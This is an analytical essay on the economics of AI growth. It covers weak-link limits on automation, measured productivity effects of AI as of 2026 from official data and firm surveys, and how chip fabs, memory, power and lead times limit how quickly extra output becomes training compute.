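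Suppose automation does stall, and machines never do more than 95% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for the last few per cent include helping a confused elderly patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. These permanent weak links would rule out endless acceleration, because growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, perhaps 0.5% a year. Before that, however, output per person could rise about 8.5 times, assuming 81% automation in 2023, as they estimate, and machines that become unlimitedly productive at every task they do. That one-off increase would raise the ceiling on training budgets by 0.9 OOMs.

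Rising wages give firms a reason to keep automating. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out that a robot too expensive to compete with today's workers becomes profitable once wages have risen enough. If machines can be built for every kind of work at some price, growth will eventually make them worth buying. Capital can then replace labour in every kind of work, including building more machines, and the shortage of people no longer limits output.

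This argument does not establish a date. It also does not cover work that buyers want a person to do, such as Trammell and Korinek's examples of childcare, sport and religious services. But few of those services go into making a computer chip. In one version of their model, machines replace people in producing capital goods, while people remain essential for producing consumer goods. The stock of machines then grows rapidly even though consumption lags. If the real economy behaved like this, the supply of computing equipment could grow much faster than GDP.

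### What measurement could settle

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Several of the quantities involved can be at least partly measured.

In a meta-analysis cited by Jones and Tonetti, Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3, while Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7 and Young 0.4 to 0.5. In the task model, these figures set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by automating. Davidson's figure of two-thirds is therefore on the high side. But all these estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and quantities, so applying them to a world with unlimited cognitive labour means extrapolating far beyond the data. Firms in that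 world might reorganise production to avoid the scarce tasks altogether.

The share of national income that computers earn is easier to track. It rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign of an elasticity below one, because as computing became abundant, its price fell faster than its use grew. If AI's share of income rose for many years while the price of a given capability kept falling, that would suggest either that AI was spreading quickly to new tasks or that it could replace other inputs more easily than an elasticity of 0.3 implies.

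Physical work may matter more than either. Machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as multiplying large matrices, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988. It means that the tasks not yet automated are often the ones where machines have the most trouble matching people. Jones mentions self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since an American defence agency held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005. If robots that can do most manual work came long after AI that can do office work, the human share of tasks would not halve every few years, however capable the AI became.

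Both the minimum and the maximum gain also assume that displaced workers find new tasks immediately, which Davidson lists among the limitations of his model in the Open Philanthropy report. If none of them move to new tasks, unlimited AI labour in half the tasks multiplies output by 4 instead of 8 at Davidson's elasticity, and by 1.35 instead of 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3. If none of them move and AI only matches the work they did, output doesn't rise.

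Jones thinks the problem is smaller when AI takes over only parts of jobs, because workers can stay where they are and do more of the rest. This seems to have happened in radiology. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists, yet Jones reports that there are now more of them, at higher pay, since they do much besides reading scans. Drivers are more exposed because a self-driving car takes over the whole job, and the gain to output then depends on how soon they find other work.

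## What AI has done to measured productivity so far

As of late 2026, people have been using modern AI chatbots for about four years, so economists can check company accounts and national statistics for the gains that task models predict. They have to separate two effects. Companies' heavy spending on data centres adds to GDP while builders and manufacturers do the work, and firms that use AI may also produce more with the same workers and equipment. The first effect ends when the spending ends, so only gains from using AI can raise the ceiling on training budgets in a lasting way.

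### Spending on data centres

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates how much spending on data centres has raised American GDP. Building and equipping them costs about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, the part of this spending above the 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3% of GDP. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, compared the economy with and without this extra spending, using FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. He estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

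The effect is small because American companies buy most of the equipment abroad. GDP adds investment and subtracts imports, so buying a $100,000 server from Taiwan leaves GDP unchanged. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending (closer to 90% for computers and 10% for construction), which removes about one percentage point of the 1.3. He notes that trade data suggest an even higher import share, which would make the effect smaller.

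Rising share prices have added about as much to GDP as the construction has. Seven companies account for around two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT, and shareholders who feel richer spend more. Furman estimates that construction and rising share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

Neither effect makes the economy grow faster for long. If data centre spending above trend settles at 1.6% of GDP, the level it is heading for by the end of 2026, the gain from the buildout levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If construction stops and the gains in AI shares disappear, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point in the year after. Because the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, the Fed also counters the extra demand with higher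 interest rates, which discourage other investment, such as housing.

Imports matter less for a ceiling set as a share of gross world product (GWP), because a server made in Taiwan still counts toward world output. Spending of 1.3% of American GDP is about 0.4% of GWP. The direct effect on world output would be that large if the factories and workers involved would otherwise have been idle, but many would not have been.

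Furman's simulation leaves out productivity gains from AI. He believes a small increase has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large".

### The official figures

The main official measure is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Productivity and Costs*, reports that labour productivity in the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of GDP, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Quarterly figures vary widely, and the rise over the full year was 2.1%.

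Labour productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If the 1.5% rate had continued, output per hour would now be about 4.5% lower. However, 2.2% is also the average growth rate since 1947.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is more useful to a forecaster because it excludes growth that comes from additional equipment. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the annual rates in its FRED data series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*.

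| Growth in the United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Total factor productivity | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Output grew by 2.6% in 2025 and the combined input of labour and capital by 1.7%, so total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.8% after rounding, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). These figures date from March, before the government revised its output data in September, so they do not match the first row exactly. Still, TFP growth slowed while firms were adopting AI, the opposite of what a large early effect would produce.

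In February, Ma (2026) reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase" (*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). But in the revised figures, growth in 2025 was only about 1.5 times the rate before 2019, and slower than in 2024.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman told the Chinese outlet Yicai in July that AI may have contributed about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). That would be about a ninth of the 4.5% gain over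 the old trend.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, was more sceptical in the same article. By his calculation, TFP did not drive the labour productivity gains of 2024 and 2025, and it was falling in 2026, although the official series shows TFP growth of 1.5% in 2024. He spoke before the September revision, which raised productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. That routine revision was larger than the whole effect that Furman attributes to AI, so national data cannot measure an effect that small, though they can rule out a very large one.

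### What firms report

The largest survey with direct questions about AI is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the sample, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%.

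*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives at American companies. On average, the executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. Their answers about how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees implied a smaller gain in revenue per worker, of about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

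The two surveys' results are closer than they look. If nine firms in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 5%, the average gain would be 0.5%. Furman guessed at a similar split when he told Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and were getting large gains.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies that adopted AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. This comparison cannot establish what AI caused. For instance, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive workers may have had more reason to adopt AI, which would hide a real benefit.

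All of this evidence is somewhat old. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that the larger survey collected replies between November 2025 and January 2026, and the survey of financial executives also closed in January. The results therefore describe what firms had done with models from 2025 and earlier.

### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

The best-known case for small effects predates these surveys. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American TFP over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, a standard result that when costs fall slightly in one part of the economy, total productivity rises by that part's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage saving.

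1. About 20% of work, weighted by its economic value, consists of tasks that AI could affect.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. Acemoglu took this figure from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%, the average of 14% in a study of customer support agents and 40% in an experiment on professional writing. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4%.
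4. The gain in TFP is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the whole decade.

Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily. GDP could rise somewhat more than TFP, since better technology also attracts investment.

He and the forecasters who expect much larger gains disagree about how many exposed tasks firms will hand over to AI and whether it will replace workers or only help them. If firms used AI for all of the exposed tasks and it replaced the workers completely, at no cost, his multiplication would give 20% times a little over half, or nearly 11%. Davidson's estimate for AI that takes over 20% of cognitive tasks was almost the same, at 10%. Those two assumptions account for the entire sixteenfold gap between 0.66% and 11%.

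The 20% figure is based on what models available in 2023 could do, and is probably too low now. Carollo and colleagues cite measurements showing that new models complete longer and longer software tasks.

Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This is just under 4% of a 40-hour week, already close to the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect after a decade. But an hour spent with AI may replace several hours of work or none, and executives are not typical workers.

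The savings on individual tasks have held up fairly well. In randomised trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, Cui and colleagues found that those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although results varied widely. The trials tested assistants that suggest code to a person, so they provide little evidence about agents that do the whole job.

The last step may leave out the most important gains, because Acemoglu counts only savings on work that firms already do. Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were most closely associated with investing in AI to develop new or better products and to reach customers, and less closely with investing only to cut costs.

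The total is also sensitive to the inputs. According to Baslandze and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used a similar method and estimated 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Over a decade, the low end comes to about Acemoglu's figure and the high end to a gain of 13%.

AI may have raised productivity in 2025 alone by about as much as Acemoglu expected over ten years. Baslandze and colleagues attribute most of that year's 0.4% to 0.8% gain to a revenue-based version of TFP. However, a firm can raise its revenue by taking customers from a competitor or by charging more, and neither makes the country more productive. Furman's estimate of 0.5 percentage points since 2019 is also close to Acemoglu's ten-year figure, but it refers to labour productivity. If either estimate is roughly right, Acemoglu's forecast will turn out too low, though the effect so far is still well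 under 1%.

Other forecasts are higher but still ordinary by historical standards. BMO Economics reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth and raise output by 1% by 2036. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Furman told Yicai that he expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

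### Why gains on tasks may not reach national output

A 26% productivity gain on a task is consistent with a national gain of less than 1%. Economists have several explanations besides the weak links discussed earlier, each with different implications for later growth.

The simplest explanation is *partial adoption*. If AI makes an executive 27% more productive for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, the gain over the whole week is 1%. A follow-up article to the survey of financial executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), calls adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 40% of the firms had not invested in AI in 2025, most often because they considered the technology too immature. The median firm, with 118 employees, planned to spend only $35,000 on it in 2026.

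If shallow use is the main problem, productivity should rise roughly in line with the hours people spend using AI, and heavy users should already be ahead. The larger gains in finance fit this prediction. The lack of a clear advantage among heavy adopters in the S&P 500 is weak evidence against it.

Workers may also spend the time they save on things that add nothing to output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates assume people use all of it productively. If they used none of it productively, they would finish tasks sooner, but output and paid hours would stay the same. The gain would appear in measured productivity only when managers gave them more work or employed fewer people.

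A third explanation is that firms have to reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity. Rinehart (2026) used the example of electricity in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. Older factories arranged their machines around one large engine, which drove them all through belts. Electric motors made a better layout possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign the building.

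Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed this idea into the *productivity J-curve* in 2021. When staff spend time redesigning a business, they create something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and later rises by more than the true improvement, tracing a J shape.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns five of them to redesign the work around AI, so production drops to 95 units and measured productivity falls by 5%. A year later the five return to production, and the new methods raise the firm's output to 110 units. Measured productivity grows by nearly 16% that year, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

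Furman sees this pattern at firms that have hired many people to explore AI but have not yet increased output. The J-curve predicts that such firms will look less productive than others for a time and then overtake them, with the earliest adopters doing so first. It also predicts a burst of TFP growth with little new investment.

Firms would have to be making unmeasured investments worth about 1% of GDP for the J-curve to hide a 1% productivity gain. In the United States, that is around $305 billion a year, or roughly $1,900 per worker. The firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend about $3,100 per employee on AI in 2026 across the whole sample, so unmeasured investment of $1,900 per worker is conceivable. But the largest companies account for much of the planned spending, and statisticians count some of it. A hidden gain of 5% or 10% would be much harder to believe.

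The last explanation is *unmeasured quality*. A bank whose chatbot answers questions at midnight serves its customers better, but its revenue stays the same unless they pay more or new customers come. Baslandze and colleagues calculated a smaller gain than the 1.8% that executives perceived, and they think quality improvements and delays in earning revenue probably account for the gap. The gap will close if revenue is only delayed, but it will remain if nobody pays for the better quality.

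The difference matters for training budgets because benefits that nobody pays for don't bring in money to buy chips. Statisticians can also overestimate inflation by missing improvements in quality, in which case real growth is higher than the official figure. But GDP in current dollars is unchanged, so a ceiling of 1% of GDP allows the same number of dollars.

### What the measured gains add to the ceiling

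Suppose that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth for five years, several times what anyone has yet measured. A ceiling of 1% of American GDP, or $305 billion in 2025, would rise to $354 billion after five years of 3% growth and $362 billion after five years of 3.5% growth, a difference of just under $9 billion. If the ceiling were instead 1% of gross world product, starting from $1.1 trillion, the extra growth would add about $31 billion.

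Nine billion dollars would pay for between two and nine training runs as large as the largest of 2026, but it is only 2.5% of the ceiling, a difference of 0.01 orders of magnitude. If chips and algorithms keep improving by a combined 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, they make up that difference in about six days.

The estimates for AI's effect so far, and the more cautious forecasts, give still smaller amounts.

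| Estimate | Effect on output | Change in a $305 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction so far (Furman) | 0.3% | $0.9 billion |
| Construction and stock market so far (Furman) | 0.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Productivity gains from AI since 2019 (Furman) | 0.5% | $1.5 billion |
| TFP gain over ten years (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | $2.0 billion |
| Executives' expectation for three years (Yotzov and colleagues) | 0.8% | $2.4 billion |
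| Gain by 2036 (Congressional Budget Office) | 1% | $3.1 billion |

Even Furman's forecast of an extra percentage point of annual productivity growth would raise the ceiling by only 10% over ten years if it passed fully into GDP. Better chips and algorithms would have the same effect in a little over three weeks. A ceiling that grows at a fixed 3% a year is therefore accurate enough for forecasts of the next few years, unless AI's effect on growth becomes many times larger than it has been.

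### Whether slow effects now rule out fast ones later

These measurements are all consistent with forecasts of explosive growth, because AI has taken over very little of the work so far and, in the task model, most of the gain comes late.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, make this argument with GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of AI investment and growth. In its standard version, the world economy may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. For growth above 30% a year, AI must be able to do about 50% to 70% of them. They then added three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers who never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

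These results depend on GATE's definition of automation, which counts a task as automated once AI systems are capable of doing it, whether or not any firm uses them. Most explanations for today's weak productivity figures concern this gap between capability and use. The standard version of GATE also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Because GATE ignores slow adoption, it can show that large gains are possible but is a poor guide to when they will arrive.

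The reply can be tested because the two views imply different results well before AI can do most work. The financial executives surveyed in late 2025 also gave forecasts for 2026, which already provide one test. Their expected changes in revenue and employment imply productivity gains of more than 2% in high-skill services and finance. If their 2026 accounts show gains of that size, delay explains much of the missing gain. If actual gains are again below 1% while executives still perceive large benefits, it becomes more likely that firms are improving quality without being paid for it, or that workers are using the saved time unproductively.

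Productivity patterns across firms and industries are more informative than the national average. National TFP growth ranged from −1.1% to 3.9% between 2021 and 2025, partly because of the pandemic, so an extra 0.1 percentage points would be undetectable. Even a full percentage point would take years to detect. Faster growth limited to the industries that use AI most would be visible sooner, especially if the same firms had looked unproductive while they reorganised.

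A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes a set of indicators for telling whether AI is still affecting the economy mostly through investment or has started to transform the labour market and productivity. At the time, the note reported limited signs of transformation in output and employment, although financial markets were reacting strongly to news about AI. Workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could have this effect, but so could higher profit margins. The fall would be stronger evidence of automation if it were largest in the industries where AI had taken over the most work.

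The most direct test is whether each further increase in automation brings a larger gain than the last. At first, the effect should be small whether AI does 5% of the work or 10%. But if firms were using AI for 30% or 40% of tasks and the economy was still growing at 2% or 3%, low adoption could no longer explain the weak productivity figures. The case that weak links, the tasks AI can't yet do, strongly limit growth would then be much better. If growth had instead reached 5% or 6% by then, the ceiling on training budgets would be rising about twice as fast as a fixed-growth forecast assumes.

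## From higher output to more compute: saving, factories and power

The ceiling on a training budget rises as soon as output does, but the extra compute comes later. People first have to invest part of the extra income instead of consuming it, investors have to choose AI over other projects, and companies have to turn the money into chips, buildings and electricity.

### Dividing the extra dollar

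The world invests roughly a quarter of its output and consumes the rest. AI capital spending accounts for almost 1% of output. If people divided an extra dollar like the average dollar, about 25 cents would go to investment, including just under one cent for AI. At most a two-hundredth of a cent would go to the largest training run.

Extra output may well be split differently from existing output. If AI produced it, AI probably looks like a better investment than before. Moving 4% of other investment into AI would double AI investment. If AI's share of output stayed the same, doubling AI investment would require the whole world economy to double. But people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, which would raise interest rates and make slow projects such as chip factories more expensive.

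Investors also tend to commit money in stages. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather fund a tenfold increase in a developer's compute than a thousandfold increase all at once, so that they can see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next tenfold increase. Each stage therefore lasts at least as long as it takes to build the computers, train a model and sell it.

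### How long each step takes

An AI chip has three main components: logic dies, which do the calculations; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies and also does the packaging for most leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

If the factories have room for an order, they can fill it in months. Epoch AI estimates that production of the logic starts about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. If the factories are full, somebody has to expand a chip factory (a *fab*) or build a new one. SemiWiki, a website about the semiconductor industry, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, saying that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

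The chips also need a building with power. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre, which uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for individual sites. The 1-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2.

| Step | Time | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips in an existing fab | 4 months | Data centre and power plant |
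| Adding machines to an existing fab | About 2 years | Data centre and power plant |
| Building a new fab | 2–3 years | Data centre and power plant |
| Bringing a new fab to full output | 1–2 years | Data centre and power plant |
| Building and equipping a gigawatt data centre | About 2 years | Fab and power plant |
| Building a large power plant | 2–3 years, or about 5 above 3 gigawatts | Fab and data centre |
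| Training run | About 4 months | None of the above |

The total time depends on what already exists. A developer with an empty, powered building needs about half a year to buy chips and four months to train, or ten months in total. If it has to build the data centre, the chips can arrive during construction, and the total is about 2.4 years. If the chips have to come from a new fab at full output, the fab takes three to five years, making the chips takes four months and training takes another four, for a total of roughly 3.7 to 5.7 years. If the fab, data centre and power plant were built one after another, the total would be eight to eleven years.

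The longest route applies to training runs near the ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that investing $30 billion in compute would require a substantial upgrade to a fab, and investing $300 billion would require new fabs. A single run at the ceiling of 1% of American GDP would cost about $305 billion. Cotra's figures for FLOP per dollar spread the price of a chip over two years of use. A four-month run uses a sixth of that time, so the run would need about $1.8 trillion of hardware, nearly two years of the world's current AI capital spending. The owner could use the hardware for other work afterwards, but manufacturers would have to make all of it before the run began.

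Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the wait by about a year. On this basis, it expected a leading developer to have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. The slowdown hasn't shown up in spending yet. The projection assumed that OpenAI's compute would keep growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, almost four times its mid-2025 rate of roughly $13 billion a year.

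### Why more money may buy few extra chips

Before new factories open, buyers with more money mostly compete for the same chips. The result depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%. If this elasticity is e, then for small changes

growth in chips = growth in spending × e ÷ (1 + e)

Suppose that chip buyers spend 10% more. If production can't respond at all, e is zero and they get the same number of chips at prices 10% higher, so a ceiling set in dollars can rise 10% without allowing any more computation. At an elasticity of 0.5, they get 3.3% more chips. At an elasticity of 4, which might be realistic once there has been time to build fabs, they get 8% more.

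TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said in June 2026 that customers wanted more chips than the company could supply (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also promised to keep prices stable (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time…'*). If a supplier doesn't raise its prices, buyers have to wait, and their extra money still buys no extra chips in the short run.

Memory is even scarcer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Spending on components by the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Higher prices explain only part of the rise in memory spending,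 because newer chips also carry much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200.

Scarcity eventually brings more supply. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. TSMC spent about $40 billion on plants and equipment in 2025. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer raised the 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and said he expected no bottlenecks in the expansion, because the company plans well ahead with its equipment suppliers. TSMC is also converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to the newer 3-nanometre one. According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), 3-nanometre volume production is due in the second half of 2027 at a new fab in Arizona and in 2028 at one in Kumamoto, Japan.

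### Yearly production and the installed stock

Training runs use the stock of installed chips, which includes those bought in earlier years. A jump in production therefore raises the stock by a smaller percentage at first, and the size of the effect depends on how fast production has been growing. If nobody retires old chips and production grows at a steady rate,

latest year's share of the stock = 1 − 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)

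When production grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the stock of all computing power ever installed, so raising production by 10% for a year raises the stock by 6%. When production grows 25% a year, the latest year's chips make up only 20% of the stock, and the same change raises it by 2%. The stock responds quickly to changes in production in 2026 because most of it is new, and it would respond more slowly if the industry's growth slowed.

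If production keeps growing at a constant rate, the stock grows at the same rate. Davidson uses this as a shortcut in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the 2023 document behind his Full Takeoff Model. The model tracks production and stock separately, which makes its projected AI progress slightly slower.

### Davidson's estimate of 22% a year

Davidson asked how fast the world could expand chip production at maximum effort. He expected this effort to follow a "wake up", when governments and large companies recognise that AI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year. From then on, he argued, manufacturing would limit the supply of compute more than willingness to pay would. He found no direct precedent, so he compared four loosely related growth rates.

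| Comparison | Growth rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% | 2012–2020 for the low figure, 2018–2020 for the high one |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 2011–2021 and 2019–2021 |
| Munitions production in wartime | 20–45% | Most countries he examined in the Second World War |
| Construction of fabs | 14–35% | Number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one, 2 to 5 years |

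These are continuous growth rates, which are slightly lower than growth measured over a full year. For example, a continuous rate of 22% gives growth of 25% over a year.

Each comparison has a weakness. Weak demand may have held back the industry's revenue, and Davidson gave this figure the least weight. TSMC could grow by taking customers and experts from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. Munitions makers could refit existing factories, but few other factories could produce advanced chips. Davidson assumed that each fab's staff could build another fab while training new workers, which he considered aggressive.

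He narrowed the last three ranges to 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%, and averaged their midpoints to get 22%. A true figure below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him. He calls the numbers in this part of his report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The estimate is for the number of chips, so it leaves out improvements in each chip and the price increases he expected scarcity to cause.

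### Growth in AI computing capacity by 2026

Actual growth has been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The installed stock has grown at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

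The 2.5-fold figure includes better chips, so it isn't directly comparable with Davidson's 22%. Dividing it by the 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar gives the growth in spending on AI chips, about 68% a year. That is 52% as a continuous rate, more than twice Davidson's central estimate and above the highest rate he thought plausible. Part of this growth may come from higher prices for scarce chips, which he deliberately left out.

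Most of the gap probably arises because Davidson estimated growth in the world's total chip production, while Epoch AI measures only AI chips. In his report, AI chips were a market of about $20 billion in an industry with revenue of $550 billion. A segment that small can grow much faster than the whole industry by using factories that would otherwise serve other customers. For this reason, Davidson left the AI chip market's growth of about 30% a year out of his average.

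In 2025, the four American designers bought over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could still get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers. Packaging and HBM had almost no other buyers left to outbid, so getting much more of them required more production.

That production grew faster than any of Davidson's comparisons. According to estimates that Epoch AI collected, TSMC's monthly capacity for the type of packaging that AI chips use grew 2.6-fold during 2024, from around 14,500 wafers to 37,500, and 1.9-fold during 2025, to 70,000. Sales of HBM also nearly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Both started from a small base, and memory makers can use some ordinary production lines for HBM, which leaves less memory for other products. TSMC's management said in July that rising component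 prices were hurting consumer markets.

TSMC's total revenue is a better test of Davidson's estimate because it covers all kinds of chips. The company expects its 2026 revenue to grow slightly more than 40% in dollars, or about 34% as a continuous rate. This is well above his 22% but within his limits. Some of the growth reflects a shift towards more expensive chips. His estimate looks somewhat low for the industry as a whole, though one boom year doesn't show what growth the industry could sustain.

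### How long AI can keep displacing other uses

AI uses 12% of advanced logic, so its use could grow about eightfold before it took the entire supply. If its use grew at 68% a year from 2025 and total production grew at Davidson's 25%, AI would take half of all advanced logic after 4.8 years and all of it after about seven. If total production didn't grow, AI would take half in less than three years.

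The room for displacement may be smaller than that. Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck as AI chips such as Rubin move to the 3-nanometre process. That process supplied only 30% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips and other processors, already brought in 66% of the company's total revenue, while smartphones brought in only 22%. AI data centres are also buying more conventional processors to run AI agents.

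Once AI chips make up most of advanced chip production, their output can grow only about as fast as the total. If production grew 25% a year and performance per dollar improved 49% a year, the computing power sold would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 9.

Electricity can be diverted to AI in a similar way. Epoch AI estimated that a 7.4-gigawatt cluster could run on the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies had recently added to their plans for 2027. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity. If the need then doubled every year, it would reach 40% of today's capacity by late 2030. Companies could not meet that need by diverting planned power stations, and would have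 to start building very large plants several years in advance.

The compute used in a single training run can grow faster than the industry's total, because a developer can use a larger fraction of existing chips. Davidson thought one run might use at most 10% of the world's yearly computation, for instance 30% of all computing power for four months. He estimated that the largest run could therefore grow 10- to 1,000-fold even if chip production stood still. Compute is also becoming more concentrated in single locations. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

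### A 10% rise in output

Suppose output rises 10% during 2027 and every spending share stays the same. In January 2028, the developer of the largest training run has 10% more money to spend. In one case, it can buy chips from existing fabs and put them in a finished building, which takes ten months including the run. In the other, it has to wait five years for a new fab. In both cases, companies then need a year to put the new model to work and raise output again.

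| | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Output has risen 10% | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Larger training run ends | Late 2028 | End of 2032 |
| New model raises output | Late 2029 | End of 2033 |
| Time for one round of the loop | 1.8 years | 6 years |
| Rounds completed in ten years | 5 | 1 |

Now suppose that each round adds half as much output as the one before. The first 10% leads to another 5%, then 2.5% and so on. The gains eventually total about 20% in both economies, but after ten years the one with the short delay has gained 19.7% and the other 15%.

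If each round adds twice as much as the one before, the delay sets the speed of growth:

growth of the gains per year = 2^(1 ÷ years per round) − 1

The gains grow 46% a year with the short delay and 12% with the long one. So if every round needed new fabs, even a loop strong enough to keep accelerating the economy would seem slow for decades.

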